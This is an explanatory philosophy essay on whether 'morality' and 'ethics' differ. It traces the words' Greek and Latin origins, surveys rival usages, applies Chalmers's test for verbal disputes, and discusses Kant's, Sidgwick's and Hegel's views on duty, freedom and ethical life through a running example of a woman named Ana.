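# Morality and Ethics: Whether the Two Words Name Different Things

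## The two words and what people have used them for

"Morality" and "ethics" are the two main English words for the subject of right and wrong, which covers how people ought to act and what sort of person it is good to be. Most speakers use them as synonyms and would mean the same thing whether they called a bribe immoral or unethical.

Many philosophers think the two words should name different things. G. W. F. Hegel distinguished an individual's conscience from the ethical life of a community. Bernard Williams treated morality as a narrow part of ethics that people could do without. Other writers make different distinctions, and some make the same distinction but swap the two words, which suggests that at least some of the disagreement is about vocabulary.

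Two older arguments, neither of them about vocabulary, underlie the debate over the two words. The first is about whether moral rules are conventions or rest on principles that anyone could reason their way to. A convention is a rule whose hold depends on a group's practice or on an authority, and which that group or authority could change. The second is about free agency, the control over their actions that people supposedly need before obligations can bind them or they can deserve blame, and whether anything remains of morality if nobody has that control. A philosopher who distinguishes morality from ethics may answer this second question differently for each.

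### Where the words came from

"Ethical" goes back to Greek. Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, divides virtue into two kinds. Intellectual virtue grows mainly through teaching, so it takes time and experience. The other kind, *ēthikē aretē*, comes from habit, and Aristotle explains its name as a slight variation on *ethos*, the Greek word for habit. He argues that people do not have this kind of virtue by nature, since they acquire it by habit and no training can give a thing a habit contrary to its nature. A stone that naturally falls, for example, will keep falling however often someone throws it upwards. Greek also has a close relative of *ethos*, spelled with a long *e*, that means a person's character.

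Latin had no matching adjective until Cicero, the Roman statesman and philosopher, made one. In *de Fato* (On Fate), written in 44 BC, he remarks that the Greeks call the part of philosophy that deals with *mores* "ethics", and that the Romans have so far called it "the philosophy of manners". He suggests that anyone who wants to enrich Latin might call it *moralis*. The Latin *mores* covers both customs and character, and Cicero gives it as the equivalent of the Greek word for character. The online Latin dictionary entry "mōrālis", on Perseus, labels the adjective "a word formed by Cicero" and lists Seneca and Quintilian among the writers who took it up. Seneca already treats "moral" as the settled name for one of the three parts of philosophy, alongside the natural and the rational.

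"Moral" began as a translation of "ethical". English translators later used it for the Greek original. David Ross's version of Aristotle's *Ethics* has "moral virtue" for *ēthikē aretē*.

The Greek and Latin roots do not support a distinction between the two words. The Conversation's *You say morals, I say ethics* concedes that translators render both roots as customs, manners or social norms, but it distinguishes the words anyway because doing so may be helpful in practice. That may be a fair reason to adopt the distinction, but it is a proposal about how to use the words.

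Cicero's coinage appears at the start of the surviving part of a book about whether people control what they do. He grants that natural causes make some people clever and others slow, but denies that they settle whether a person sits or walks. One of his examples is the physiognomist Zopyrus, who looked at Socrates and pronounced him stupid and lecherous. Cicero answers that such inclinations may well come from nature, but that will, study and discipline can root them out.

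### Ana's choice

Suppose Ana has promised her father that she will care for him. People in her town expect daughters to stay. An employer abroad has offered her a job that would give her the life she wants. Her upbringing makes it hard for her even to treat the offer as a real option.

Ana's decision involves a promise, a local expectation, a hope for her own life and a state of mind she did not choose. People who separate ethics from morality sort these into different categories.

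### Five usages

The plainest usage makes no distinction between the two words. Brink (2013) wrote on the website AskPhilosophers that people often use them "more or less interchangeably", both in philosophy and in ordinary talk. On the same site, Stairs (2007) described a man at a university reception who demanded to know the difference. Stairs said that in his experience philosophers do not draw a sharp one. The man told him he was wrong, but Stairs never found out what distinction he had in mind.

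Blum (2005), in *Ethics and Morality*, points out that English speakers say "professional ethics" more naturally than "professional morals". He does not think this difference in idiom reveals anything deep, since they are equally happy to say "role morality". He finds a somewhat bigger difference in talk about sex, where people who condemn premarital intercourse call it immoral, and "unethical" would sound odd. Blum suspects that this use of "immoral" may depend on the idea of a natural order, perhaps a religious one, that an act can violate without harming anybody.

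In the classroom usage, ethics is the study of morality. Moore and Crisp (2005) gave different answers to the same question on AskPhilosophers, and Moore described this usage. He said people sometimes use "morality" for the systems of conduct that societies and individuals try to live by, and "ethics" for the philosophical inquiry into whether those systems have any basis in fact. He added that as far as he knew this was not standard, and he had a good counterexample: "I question his ethics" is a remark about a man's conduct, not his philosophical research. Crisp's *Ethics* (2011), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the philosophical study of the subject as only one of four senses of "ethics". The other three are the values and customs of a particular group, the specific system that involves rightness and guilt, and the actual principles within that system.

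Writers on business and the professions tend to use "ethics" for the code of an organisation or community and "morals" for a person's private beliefs. EBSCO's *Ethics vs. Morality*, a reference article, ties ethics to the codes of professions, religions and organisations, and morality to personal beliefs, though it blurs the contrast by also putting "societal standards" under morality. Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, an entry in an encyclopedia of cognitive science, reports a similar usage among scholars, with morality as the individual's sense of right and wrong and ethics as a community's standards. Barrett adds that others contest this usage and that there may be no difference.

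Other sources do the reverse, treating morals as inherited and ethics as something a person works out. An article in The Conversation assigns ethics to the individual and morals to widely shared communal norms. The Ethics Centre's *Ethics, morality & law* (2016) defines ethics as a process of reflection in which people decide by their values, principles and purpose instead of by unthinking habit.

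These last two usages cannot both be right as accounts of what the English words mean. In Ana's case, her neighbours' expectation that daughters stay is a community standard, which Barrett's scholars would call a matter of ethics and The Conversation's writer would call a matter of morals. They would reverse the labels for Ana's own view of what she should do.

Even writers who agree on the labels disagree about which side deserves more respect. The Ethics Centre puts reflection on the side of ethics. The Conversation's writer thinks that an individual's ethical answer is prone to a kind of egotism, and that the better question is how we should live together, which people can answer only by talking to everyone affected. The article's example, choosing a career, is close to Ana's. The ethical part is thinking about one's talents and work-life balance, and the moral part begins when the chooser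 sees that the decision affects her family and community and discusses it with them.

In the remaining usage, which matters most to philosophers, "ethics" covers the whole question of how to live, including every value that might figure in a person's life, such as friendship, well-being and even aesthetic qualities. "Morality" covers only the part about what is forbidden, permitted or required. Crisp gave this answer on AskPhilosophers the day after Moore gave his. On this view, Ana's promise to her father belongs to morality, while the life she could have abroad belongs to ethics even if nobody is obliged to give it to her or to seek it.

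Williams is the source most people cite for this distinction, but Blum says plainly that common usage does not support him. That seems right, since hardly anyone outside philosophy would call Ana's hopes for her career an ethical matter but not a moral one. But Blum also thinks the idea of a broader and a narrower understanding of the subject has been influential, whatever the two are called.

Some scholars decline to draw a sharp boundary between ethics and morality. In *Four Lectures on Ethics*, the anthropologists Lambek, Das and colleagues (2020) prefer to study what is at stake for people in ethical matters, in public and in private.

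### Descriptive and normative morality

Even someone who treats "morality" and "ethics" as synonyms needs to separate two senses of "morality". Gert and Gert (2025), in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Morality*, call them descriptive and normative. In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a society, group or person in fact accepts. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would accept under specified conditions, whether or not anyone has ever followed it.

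They offer a comparison with food. "Food" could mean whatever people regard as food, which is an inconsistent collection, since people eat some things that have no nutritional value and don't eat many things that do. Or it could mean what people would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed. The inconsistency of the first collection is no reason to give up on the second.

Neither sense is easy to define. A definition of the descriptive sense has to distinguish a society's moral codes from its other codes, such as law, which has written rules, penalties and officials. Subject matter cannot distinguish them, because someone could grow up believing that it is morally wrong for adult men to wear shorts. Function apparently cannot either, because many nonmoral judgments also help a society hold together, and some actual moralities are dysfunctional. One could pick out the code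 that people in the society treat as most important, but a large society may have no single such code. When a religious group's code conflicts with the wider society's, it is unclear whether to speak of two moralities or of one morality with a conflict inside it. The Gerts doubt that all descriptive moralities share any content beyond some concern about harm to at least some people.

The normative sense is hard to define for a different reason. Rational people might all accept a code of prudence too, and prudence is not morality. So a definition must add something, such as impartiality or the function of enabling people to live together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry favors defining morality as the *informal public system* that all rational persons would endorse under the stated conditions. A system of norms is public if everyone it applies to can know it and would not be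 irrational to follow it. It is informal if it has no referee and no procedure that settles every case. Professional basketball is a formal public system, and a pickup game is an informal one. Unlike a pickup game, morality is a system that no rational person can quit.

Some philosophers think the normative sense refers to nothing. Relativists such as Gilbert Harman and Jesse Prinz hold that the only moralities are the actual codes of societies and individuals.

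In Ana's town, the rule that daughters stay is part of morality in the descriptive sense if people there hold it as a moral rule and not just as a habit. It is part of morality in the normative sense only if all rational people would accept a rule that binds daughters but not sons, which is doubtful. The rule against breaking promises is much more likely to qualify. According to the Gerts, every philosopher who thinks that normative morality exists and tries to say what it contains includes that rule. The daughters' rule looks like a convention, while the promise rule looks like something more. The psychological experiments of Elliot Turiel and his critics bear on whether ordinary people sort rules this way.

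People disagree about which word goes with which sense. Stairs has met people who use "ethics" for what people think is right and "morality" for what really is right. *Morality and Moral Reasoning*, a textbook chapter, reverses the labels, treating morality as relative to a culture or religion and ethics as going beyond such differences and aiming at universality.

### A test for the distinction

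*Verbal Disputes*, by Chalmers, gives a method for handling this sort of muddle. It begins with a story from William James in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north of it, then the east, the south and the west, but not if it means being first in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Once the people arguing see this, they have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal when the parties' apparent disagreement about the world arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. To test for this, he bars the expression and asks the parties to say what they still disagree about. If they can, the dispute was about more than the word.

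The same idea applies to a pair of words. If everyone swapped "ethics" and "morality", or merged them into one word, would any claim be lost?

The difference between "professional ethics" and "role morality" is a verbal distinction, a difference only in how people use words, because a single phrase could replace both without loss. *Moral Disjunction and Role Coadunation in Business and the Professions* discusses what happens when a job conflicts with a person's private standards. Its examples include a saleswoman who feels that she ought not to reveal information that might jeopardize a deal, and a lawyer who feels compelled to mislead a jury for a guilty client. A writer who uses "ethics" for the office and "morals" for the home might say that the lawyer's ethics conflict with his morals. If the two words are merged, the sentence becomes "his morals conflict with his morals", and the claim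 is lost. This distinction is substantive, because the two sets of standards would differ whatever anyone called them. It can still be expressed without the two nouns, as the article does by contrasting the "moral standards of a role" with "personal morality".

Some writers use "ethics" for what a community expects and "morality" for what an individual believes, while others use the words the opposite way. If the two groups exchanged vocabularies, each could still make every claim about the world that it made before. The distinction between what a group expects and what a person believes is substantive, but the disagreement about which word names which is verbal, and readers can ignore it.

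The classroom usage, in which ethics is the study of morality, does separate two things, since "morality is the study of morality" is nonsense. But the distinction is of little interest, because nobody ever denied that a code differs from the study of it, and "moral philosophy" is a good name for the study. Chalmers suggests asking what depends on any suspicious dispute, and not much depends on this one.

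The wide and narrow usage does better. If its two terms are merged, the claim that morality is only one part of ethics becomes the claim that morality is only one part of morality. Stated without either noun, the lost claim is that obligations are only some of the reasons that bear on how to live, and that they need not always outweigh the others. Many philosophers would reject the last part. The Gerts report that it is common to hold, as a matter of definition, that nobody should ever violate a moral requirement for non-moral reasons. Ana's decision depends on this point. If obligations always outweigh other reasons, then once she has established that her promise binds her, the life she wants abroad cannot count against keeping it. If they do not, she has to weigh that life against her promise.

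A distinction can be substantive and still be wrong. Brink says that Williams's contrast, which he also finds in Elizabeth Anscombe, rests on substantive and potentially controversial claims. One is that nobody can justify impartial concern for others by starting from an agent's own projects and commitments. A critic who thinks this is possible will see much less reason to separate morality from ethics.

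The test has two limits. First, people may need the barred word to state their disagreement. Chalmers imagines a language whose only moral term is "good". Speakers barred from using it may be unable to state a moral disagreement that they still have. The danger is small for English speakers who give up "moral" and "ethical", because they keep "ought", "owe" and "blame", but it would be a mistake to bar those words too and then conclude that no disagreement was left. Second, a word sometimes matters because of its associations. Chalmers's example is "torture", since calling an act torture can change how people treat it. Calling somebody's sex life "immoral" works in a similar way.

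Chalmers first applies his method within philosophy to free will. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists hold that people can have free will even if determinism is true, and their opponents deny it. Suppose Ana stays, and a compatibilist and an opponent argue about whether, given her upbringing, she stayed of her own free will. Chalmers's method is to bar the phrase "free will" and ask each of them how far Ana is responsible for staying. If they agree on that, and agree that she is not responsible in some stronger way that would make her deserve credit for it, they were arguing only about the phrase. If they still disagree about what she deserves, they disagree about responsibility, and choosing different words won't settle it.

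## Kant: morality as rational law, and its dependence on freedom

Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, held that moral requirements are laws that any rational being can discover by reasoning, and that they bind only beings who are free. Most later philosophers who separate morality from ethics either keep part of this view or try to move away from it. When Hegel and Bernard Williams treat morality as only one part of ethics, they largely mean morality as Kant understood it.

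### Why custom cannot create a duty

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant starts from the premise, which he thinks everyone already believes, that a moral law such as "you ought not to lie" holds with absolute necessity for any rational being, human or not. Facts about human nature or a particular society could not support such a law, because they could have been different. He concludes that the ground of obligation must lie in reason alone, and that people can know it *a priori*, without relying on experience.

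Kant also distinguishes two kinds of instruction. A hypothetical imperative, such as "don't lie if you want to keep your good name", applies only to people who have a certain aim. Anyone who stops caring about their good name can ignore it. A categorical imperative, such as "don't lie, even if no disgrace would follow", applies whatever a person wants. A rule that depended on the neighbours' approval would be hypothetical, since someone who didn't care about that approval would have no reason to follow it.

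Kant notes in *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* that Latin *mores* and German *Sitten* originally meant only manners or a way of life. He doesn't think this history matters, because nobody can learn how people ought to act by observing how they do act. *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) includes a table of rival foundations for morality, among them education, which Kant associates with Montaigne, and a country's civil constitution, which he associates with Mandeville. He rejects both because they rest on experience. Elsewhere in the book he calls custom a merely "subjective necessity", a feeling that things must be so, which doesn't show whether they must.

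Good examples can't create a duty either. Kant argues that to choose someone as a model, a person must already have a standard for judging the model good, and he applies this even to the Jesus of the Gospels. A duty also doesn't depend on anyone having fulfilled it, so people would owe their friends pure honesty even if there had never been an honest friend.

This argument depends on its opening claim that moral laws have absolute necessity. A relativist such as Gilbert Harman would reject that claim, so the argument gives him no reason to change his mind. It does show that anyone who believes in categorical duties should stop looking to custom for their source. Kant acknowledges this limit when he says that the first two sections of the *Groundwork* only analyse the concept of morality. He still has to show that morality is "no figment of the mind", and he needs freedom to do so.

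### The universal law and the lying promise

A hypothetical imperative gets its content from some aim, but a categorical imperative has no aim to supply its content. Kant thinks it can therefore require only that a person's maxim, the principle on which he acts, be fit to be a law for everybody. He concludes that there is a single categorical imperative: act only on a maxim that you can also will to be a universal law.

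In the best-known application, a man needs money. He knows that he will never be able to repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay by a certain date. Kant has him state his maxim, roughly "when I am short of money, I will borrow it and promise to pay it back, although I know I never will", and then imagine that everyone in difficulty acts this way as a matter of natural law. In that world nobody would believe a promise to repay, and people would laugh at it as an empty pretence. But the man's plan works only if the lender believes him. He can't consistently will both his maxim and the universal law, since the law would make it impossible to get money in the way he intends.

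The contradiction between the maxim and the universal law exists even if nobody ever discovers the lie, so the argument is not a warning about consequences. Kant considers those separately and grants that a false promise can sometimes be prudent. The liar might later lose more through lost trust than he gained from the loan, but he might also get away with it.

Some maxims, unlike that of the lying promise, are conceivable as universal laws without contradiction, but nobody could will the result. For example, a comfortable man decides to take nothing from other people and to give them no help. Kant thinks the human race could survive under such a law, and perhaps do better than it does when people chatter about sympathy and cheat each other whenever they can. But the man can't will that world, because he will sometimes need help himself.

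Allen Wood, in the notes to his translation of the *Groundwork*, argues that apart from the duty to help others, the universal law test can only rule out particular maxims. It can show that the man mustn't make this promise, but it can't establish a positive duty to keep promises. Wood points out that in Kant's later work nearly all the ethical duties rest on another version of the imperative, which tells people to treat humanity as an end in itself. He adds that Kant denies there that anyone can or need prove that people ought to keep their promises. Hegel went further and charged that the universal law is empty.

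### Legality, morality and the doctrine of virtue

Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same price. The shopkeeper may do this because it is good for business. If so, he does what duty requires, but not because duty requires it, and his honesty has no moral worth. For Kant, moral worth depends on the principle behind an action, not on its results. A good will that achieved nothing would still "shine like a jewel". Williams later criticised this idea as an attempt to shelter morality from luck.

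Kant later named this contrast in the general introduction to his *Metaphysics of Morals*, which came out in two parts in 1797, the first probably in January and the second in August (Wood 2012, *The metaphysics of morals (1797)*). He says that an action has *legality*, as the shopkeeper's prices do, if it agrees with the law, whatever the motive. It has *morality* if the idea of duty is also the motive.

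In the same work, "ethics" means one part of morals. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, the introduction to the second part, Kant recalls that the ancients used the word for all of moral philosophy, and that later writers found it better to reserve it for duties that external laws cannot cover. He accepts the narrower usage and divides morals into the doctrine of right, which deals with duties that other people may enforce, and ethics, or the doctrine of virtue.

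Kant argues that external laws cannot cover every duty because nobody can force another person to have an end, or aim. A court can make a rich man hand over money for the poor, but it cannot make him adopt their happiness as an aim, because a person has to set his aims for himself. Kant thinks people have a duty to adopt two such aims, their own perfection and the happiness of others. He adds in *General Divisions of the Metaphysic of Morals* that a law can command actions that might lead someone towards the right aim, though the person may perform them all without ever adopting it.

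Promises show how the two parts fit together. According to Kant, the duty to keep a contract belongs to the doctrine of right, since the other party can enforce it. The same duty also belongs to ethics, where the thought of duty should be motive enough when nobody can enforce it. All duties therefore belong to ethics in one way or another, including those that begin in law. Right and virtue differ mainly in the motive that each requires.

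Most later writers distinguish ethics from morality differently than Kant does. Some contrast a community's code with an individual's conscience, but Kant thinks reason prescribes the duties on both sides of his distinction to everyone. Others use "ethics" for the wide question of how to live and "morality" for the narrower question of obligation. Kant's ethics is also a doctrine of duties, and a person's own happiness matters in it mainly because misery tempts people to do wrong.

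Kant did not use the two words consistently. In 1785 he used "ethics" for the whole science of the laws of freedom and said that its purely rational part "could properly be called morals". By 1797 he used "morals" for the whole and "ethics" for a part of it. The choice of labels is a verbal matter, but the division between right and virtue is substantive because it involves a claim about coercion. Other people may compel someone to pay a debt, but they cannot compel him to care about his creditor.

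### Freedom and the moral law

In the third section of the *Groundwork*, Kant tries to show that the moral law really does bind people. He describes the will as the power of rational beings to make things happen, and he calls it free if it can do this without being determined by "alien causes", which include a person's own desires. To explain what freedom is, and not only what it excludes, he argues that every kind of cause operates by laws, so a free will must have a law too. It wouldn't be free if that law came from outside, so it must be a law to itself, which he calls autonomy. A law that doesn't depend on any desire can only require people to act on maxims that could be universal laws, which is the categorical imperative. Kant concludes that "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same".

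The last step is the most doubtful. Suppose a man makes it his law to put his family first and never departs from it. He seems to have given himself a law without accepting the categorical imperative. Kant would answer that the man has taken his law from his affections, which are part of nature. Anyone who thinks of their affections as part of themselves, and not as an outside influence, will find this hard to accept.

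Kant still has to show that people are free. He argues that someone who is reasoning cannot regard his own judgments as caused by an outside influence, because he would then be attributing them to impulse rather than reason. He concludes that rational beings can act only under the idea of freedom. Kant thinks this is enough, since the laws that would bind a free being also bind one who can only act as though he were free.

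Kant then raises a difficulty for his own argument, "a kind of circle". People assume they are free in order to think of themselves as subject to moral laws, and then say they are subject to those laws because they are free. Since freedom and giving oneself a law are both autonomy, neither can independently support the other.

Kant's solution relies on a distinction between the world as it appears to the senses and things as they are in themselves. In the world of sense, natural laws determine everything people do, so Kant accepts a form of determinism about all observable actions. As reasoners, however, people also belong to what he calls the world of understanding, where the laws come from reason. A being who belonged only to the world of understanding would always act morally, while one who belonged only to the world of sense would always follow its desires. Human beings belong to both,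 so they experience the moral law as an "ought".

This is a clever account of why morality feels like a demand that one can fail to meet, but it breaks the circle only if people have a separate reason to place themselves in the world of understanding. Kant points to reason, which he thinks goes far beyond anything the senses could supply. A determinist can agree that reason is remarkable and still think it has causes. Later in the same section, Kant concedes that freedom is an idea whose "objective reality is doubtful in itself".

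Three years later he reversed the order. In the second *Critique*, Kant describes a deduction of the moral law as "vainly sought" and uses the moral law to establish freedom. He calls freedom the *ratio essendi* of the moral law, its ground of being, because without freedom there would be no moral law in us. He calls the moral law the *ratio cognoscendi* of freedom, the ground of knowing it, because without the moral law nobody would have good reason to believe in freedom. People are not directly aware of being free, and experience shows them only natural causes, but they are directly aware that some actions are required of them. Kant calls this awareness a "fact of reason" because they can't derive it from anything they knew before.

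Kant illustrates the point with a man who says he cannot resist his lust when the opportunity arises. If there were a gallows outside the house, ready to hang him as soon as he had satisfied it, he would surely find that he could control himself. His restraint would come from fear of death, so it would show only that one desire can overcome another. Now suppose that his ruler threatens him with the same death unless he gives false evidence against an honourable man. He may not be willing to say that he would refuse, but he has to admit that he could, even though his strongest desire would lead him to lie. Kant concludes that the man judges he can refuse because he knows he ought to.

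The example is persuasive as a description of how people think about themselves, but weaker as proof that they are free. A determinist can say that the man is mistaken about what he could do, or that "I could refuse" means only that he would refuse if he cared more about honesty than about his life. Kant would insist that the man's awareness of his duty is certain and that no theory about natural causes can undermine it, since such theories apply only to appearances, but this reply gives no argument for freedom to someone who isn't certain that any duty binds him. The inference from "ought" to "can" is still central to arguments about free will.

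The reversal also leaves morality just as dependent on freedom. It changes what people know first, but if nobody were free in Kant's sense, his moral law would bind nobody. Kant defends against this possibility by claiming that theoretical reason can never settle whether anyone is free.

### Sidgwick's objection

In *The Kantian Conception of Free Will* (1888), the English moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick argues that Kant treated two ideas of freedom as one. Sidgwick calls the first "Good" or "Rational" freedom, which a person has to the extent that he acts as reason directs. The second is "Neutral" or "Moral" freedom, the power to choose between good and evil, which a person uses just as much in choosing evil. Sidgwick accepts each use of the word on its own. The first fits ordinary speech, since people talk of being slaves to their passions but not of being slaves to reason. But if a man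 is free only in so far as he acts rationally, he can't also freely choose to act irrationally.

Sidgwick finds both ideas in Kant. Kant needs Neutral freedom when he discusses blame. He says that a thief could have left the theft undone, even though earlier events determined it, because the thief's whole character is the product of a free choice made outside time. He says the same even of people so wicked in childhood that they seem to have been born that way. To connect freedom with the moral law, Kant needs Good freedom. In the *Groundwork*, he says that a free will is a cause that acts by unchangeable laws, which turn out to be moral laws. On that account the thief did not act freely, so it is hard to see how he can deserve blame.

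Sidgwick thinks Kant would lose something important by giving up either idea of freedom. If Kant keeps only Neutral freedom, he has to drop the stirring thought that people realise their true selves by obeying the moral law and become subject to brute nature when they disobey it, because a scoundrel would express his true self as fully as a saint, and natural causes would determine both their lives equally. If Kant keeps only Good freedom, he loses his explanation of how anyone can be responsible for doing wrong.

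A Kantian can answer Sidgwick, who builds his case on Kant's earlier books, with a distinction Kant made in 1797. Kant uses two German words, *Wille* and *Willkür*, that are both usually translated as "will". *Wille* is practical reason, which gives the law. *Willkür* is the power of choice, with which a person adopts maxims and acts on them. Kant says that only *Willkür* is free. *Wille* is neither free nor unfree, since it gives laws and doesn't act. The thief knows through reason that he shouldn't steal, but with his power of choice he adopts the maxim of stealing anyway. The Kantian can then say that when Kant ties freedom to the moral law, he is describing the law that reason gives to every free chooser, including those who break it.

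That removes the absurd result that only good acts are free, but Kant complicates the reply by refusing to define the freedom of *Willkür* as the ability to choose for or against the law. Experience shows that people do choose against it, but he says only the capacity to follow reason's law is properly a power, and the possibility of departing from it is a lack of power. Owen Ware, who has written on the early controversy over Kant's theory of freedom, calls this position "moral necessitarianism" and contrasts it with a freedom of indifference.

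The power to obey the moral law can be compared to the ability to add. Being able to add means being able to get sums right, and getting them wrong is not a second ability. Someone who can add and makes a mistake could still have got the answer right. In the same way, the thief could have obeyed the moral law but didn't, so he is to blame. But people don't usually choose to get their sums wrong, whereas the thief chose to steal. Kant admits that we cannot conceive how a rational being can choose against its own reason. His distinction therefore answers the charge of contradiction but leaves free wrongdoing unexplained.

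Sidgwick did not think reason needs Kant's kind of freedom. In *Methods of Ethics* he says that a rational action remains rational however completely earlier causes determine it. If he is right, people could discover moral principles by reasoning and act on them even if determinism were true and they lacked such freedom, though whether they would then deserve blame is a separate question.

Kant would begin with Ana's promise. If she left, her maxim might be to drop a promise of care whenever a better life came along. If that were a universal law, nobody could rely on such a promise, so she can't will it. Her neighbours' expectation adds no moral reason to stay. The job counts for something, since developing her talents is a duty, though a looser one. If she stays only because she fears the town's disapproval, her conduct has legality but no morality. Kant describes a man who won't give up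 a pleasure, whatever he may lose by it, but who gives it up at once, though reluctantly, when he finds that it would make him neglect his sick father. Kant says this man shows his freedom in the highest degree precisely because he cannot resist the voice of duty.

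## Hegel: individual conscience and the ethical life of a community

G. W. F. Hegel agreed with Kant that duties need rational grounds, but he denied that a person can discover his duties by testing his own principles. In the introduction to the *Philosophy of Right* (1821), he remarks that people usually take *Moralität* and *Sittlichkeit* to mean the same thing and that the words share an etymology, but he sees no reason why they shouldn't name different concepts. He uses *Moralität*, or morality, for the standpoint of the individual will that judges by its own conscience and insight. He uses *Sittlichkeit*, translated as "ethical life", for the duties and attachments that exist in a community's family, economic and political institutions. He adds that Kant's practical philosophy stays wholly within morality and makes ethical life impossible.

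Hegel admits that the choice of labels is his own, so a reader could swap or replace "morality" and "ethical life" without affecting his objection to Kant. He argues that a person who reasons from the idea of duty alone will never reach any particular duty, and needs the institutions he lives in to supply one.

### Freedom in three stages

Hegel rejects the ordinary idea that freedom means doing what one likes. A person who does what he likes picks among impulses that nature or circumstances have given him, so he depends on something he didn't choose. Hegel says both sides of the old controversy over free will had this power of picking in mind, and that the determinists were right to object that what people pick from comes from outside them. He thinks a will is fully free only when it wills something that expresses its own free and rational nature. He uses "right" to mean anything that gives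 such a will real existence in the world, from a piece of property to a constitution. He goes through three kinds of right, from the least rich to the richest.

*Abstract right* concerns people simply as owners. By owning something, a person gives his will an outward existence that other people can acknowledge, and in a contract two owners acknowledge each other. But abstract right contains only prohibitions, which apply whatever a person's motives, and it has no judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hegel's Social and Political Philosophy* explains that, for Hegel, a victim who punishes a thief where there are no laws or courts is taking revenge, which is a new wrong that invites another. To stop the cycle, somebody has to want what is right because it is right, and not because he is the injured party.

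*Morality* adds this inner side. A person has the right to answer only for what he knew and intended. Oedipus killed his father without knowing who he was, so Hegel thinks nobody can accuse him of parricide, although the heroes of Greek tragedy accepted responsibility for everything they did. People also have a right to find satisfaction in their own actions. Hegel calls this right the pivot between antiquity and modern times, and he dismisses the view that a duty counts only if performed with distaste. Above all, a person has the right to recognise only what he himself sees as rational.

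But good intentions don't cancel other people's rights. Hegel said in his lectures, which editors later drew on for additions to the book, that St Crispin's theft of leather to make shoes for the poor was moral but wrong. He judged a starving man who steals bread differently, because the baker loses one loaf, while the man would otherwise lose his life and with it every right he has.

For Hegel, morality can't stand alone because it requires a person only to do what is right and to promote welfare, his own and other people's, without specifying what these consist in or what to do when they conflict. The good therefore remains something that ought to exist. In *ethical life* it already exists, in laws and institutions that people live by and regard as their own. Hegel told his students that right and morality both need the support of ethical life, and he compared right to ivy growing round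 a tree.

The order of the stages isn't historical. Hegel discusses property before the family but denies that it existed first. He argues that people can think about an owner or a private conscience in isolation, but that both have always depended on a society.

### The deposit

Hegel's main argument that morality lacks content is known as the emptiness charge or the empty formalism objection. According to *The Original Empty Formalism Objection* (2021), Hermann Andreas Pistorius had already made it in a 1786 review of the *Groundwork*, where he objected that Kant's imperative needs a prior conception of the good. Hegel made the charge in 1802, in the essay *On the Scientific Ways of Treating Natural Law*, using one of Kant's own examples.

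Kant asks whether he may enrich himself by keeping a deposit, something that another person has left in his care, when nobody can prove that he received it. He answers that the principle of keeping such deposits would destroy itself as a universal law, because nobody would make deposits. Hegel asks what contradiction there would be in that. The absence of deposits might conflict with other things that people need, but then those needs would rule out keeping the deposit, rather than the bare idea of a universal law. Hegel says that if there is property, then property must be property, and if there is no property, then nothing may count as property. Both statements are tautologies, so neither can show that property ought to exist.

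Hegel repeats the argument more generally in the *Philosophy of Right*. A world without property involves no contradiction, and neither does the death of the whole human race. Theft is a contradiction only if people have already settled, on other grounds, that property should exist and be respected. He concludes that nobody can derive particular duties from Kant's principle, that it gives no criterion for judging proposed duties, and that people could use it to justify any wrong.

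In *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous?*, Freyenhagen (2011) treats emptiness, uselessness and danger as three objections. It helps to keep them apart, because a test that generated no duties might still rule out many wrong acts.

The usual Kantian reply is that Kant's universal-law test doesn't have to produce duties from nothing, because it examines a maxim that somebody already has. The man with the deposit has another person's money and plans to profit by denying that he has it. Like the man with the lying promise, he can't will the universal law along with his plan, because the law would leave him with no deposit to keep, even though a world without deposits is coherent. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, defends this kind of reading, on which the law would defeat the agent's own purpose.

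Hegel acknowledges part of this reply in the early essay, where he says that a maxim has content even though the pure will has none. But he thinks reason can only approve whatever content it receives. The deposit example shows that this is wrong, since reason rejects the man's maxim. The reply therefore answers both the charge that the test gives no criterion at all and the charge that any wrong will pass it.

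Kant's universal law test doesn't settle every case. A man who thinks that private property is a bad institution might keep deposits left with him in order to destroy the trust it relies on. If everyone did the same, he would get what he wanted, so his purpose doesn't conflict with the universal law. If he acts wrongly, the reason must lie elsewhere. A Kantian can say that he uses the depositor as a mere means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with Kant's defenders that Hegel unfairly ignores the other versions of the categorical imperative. A follower of Hegel would answer that nobody can tell what it is to wrong a depositor without knowing what ownership and trust involve, and that people learn this from their institutions.

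The dispute between Kantians and Hegelians is still open, and Freyenhagen argues that the recent Kantian replies face significant difficulties. *Moral Law, Conscience and Reconciliation* (2024) reads Hegel's charge more narrowly, as an attack on Kant's test of whether a maxim can be conceived as a universal law, and not directly on his further test of whether anyone could will it to be one. Jürgen Habermas replaced the individual's test with agreement among everyone concerned, but *Does Hegel's Critique of Kant's Moral Theory Apply to Discourse Ethics?* argues that some of Hegel's objections apply to his version too.

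### Conscience without a standard

If the idea of duty has no content, the individual must supply some, and Hegel calls the power to do so conscience. He describes conscience as "a sanctuary which it would be sacrilege to violate", provided that it is knowledge of what is truly good. But a person can be completely certain and still be wrong, and Hegel plays on the similarity between *Gewissen* (conscience) and *Gewissheit* (certainty). Someone who appeals only to his own conscience treats his certainty as if it settled the matter. He might be certain of a sound principle, or he might have elevated his own self-will into a principle, and he would feel equally certain in both cases. Hegel concludes that a person with only this kind of conscience is always on the verge of evil.

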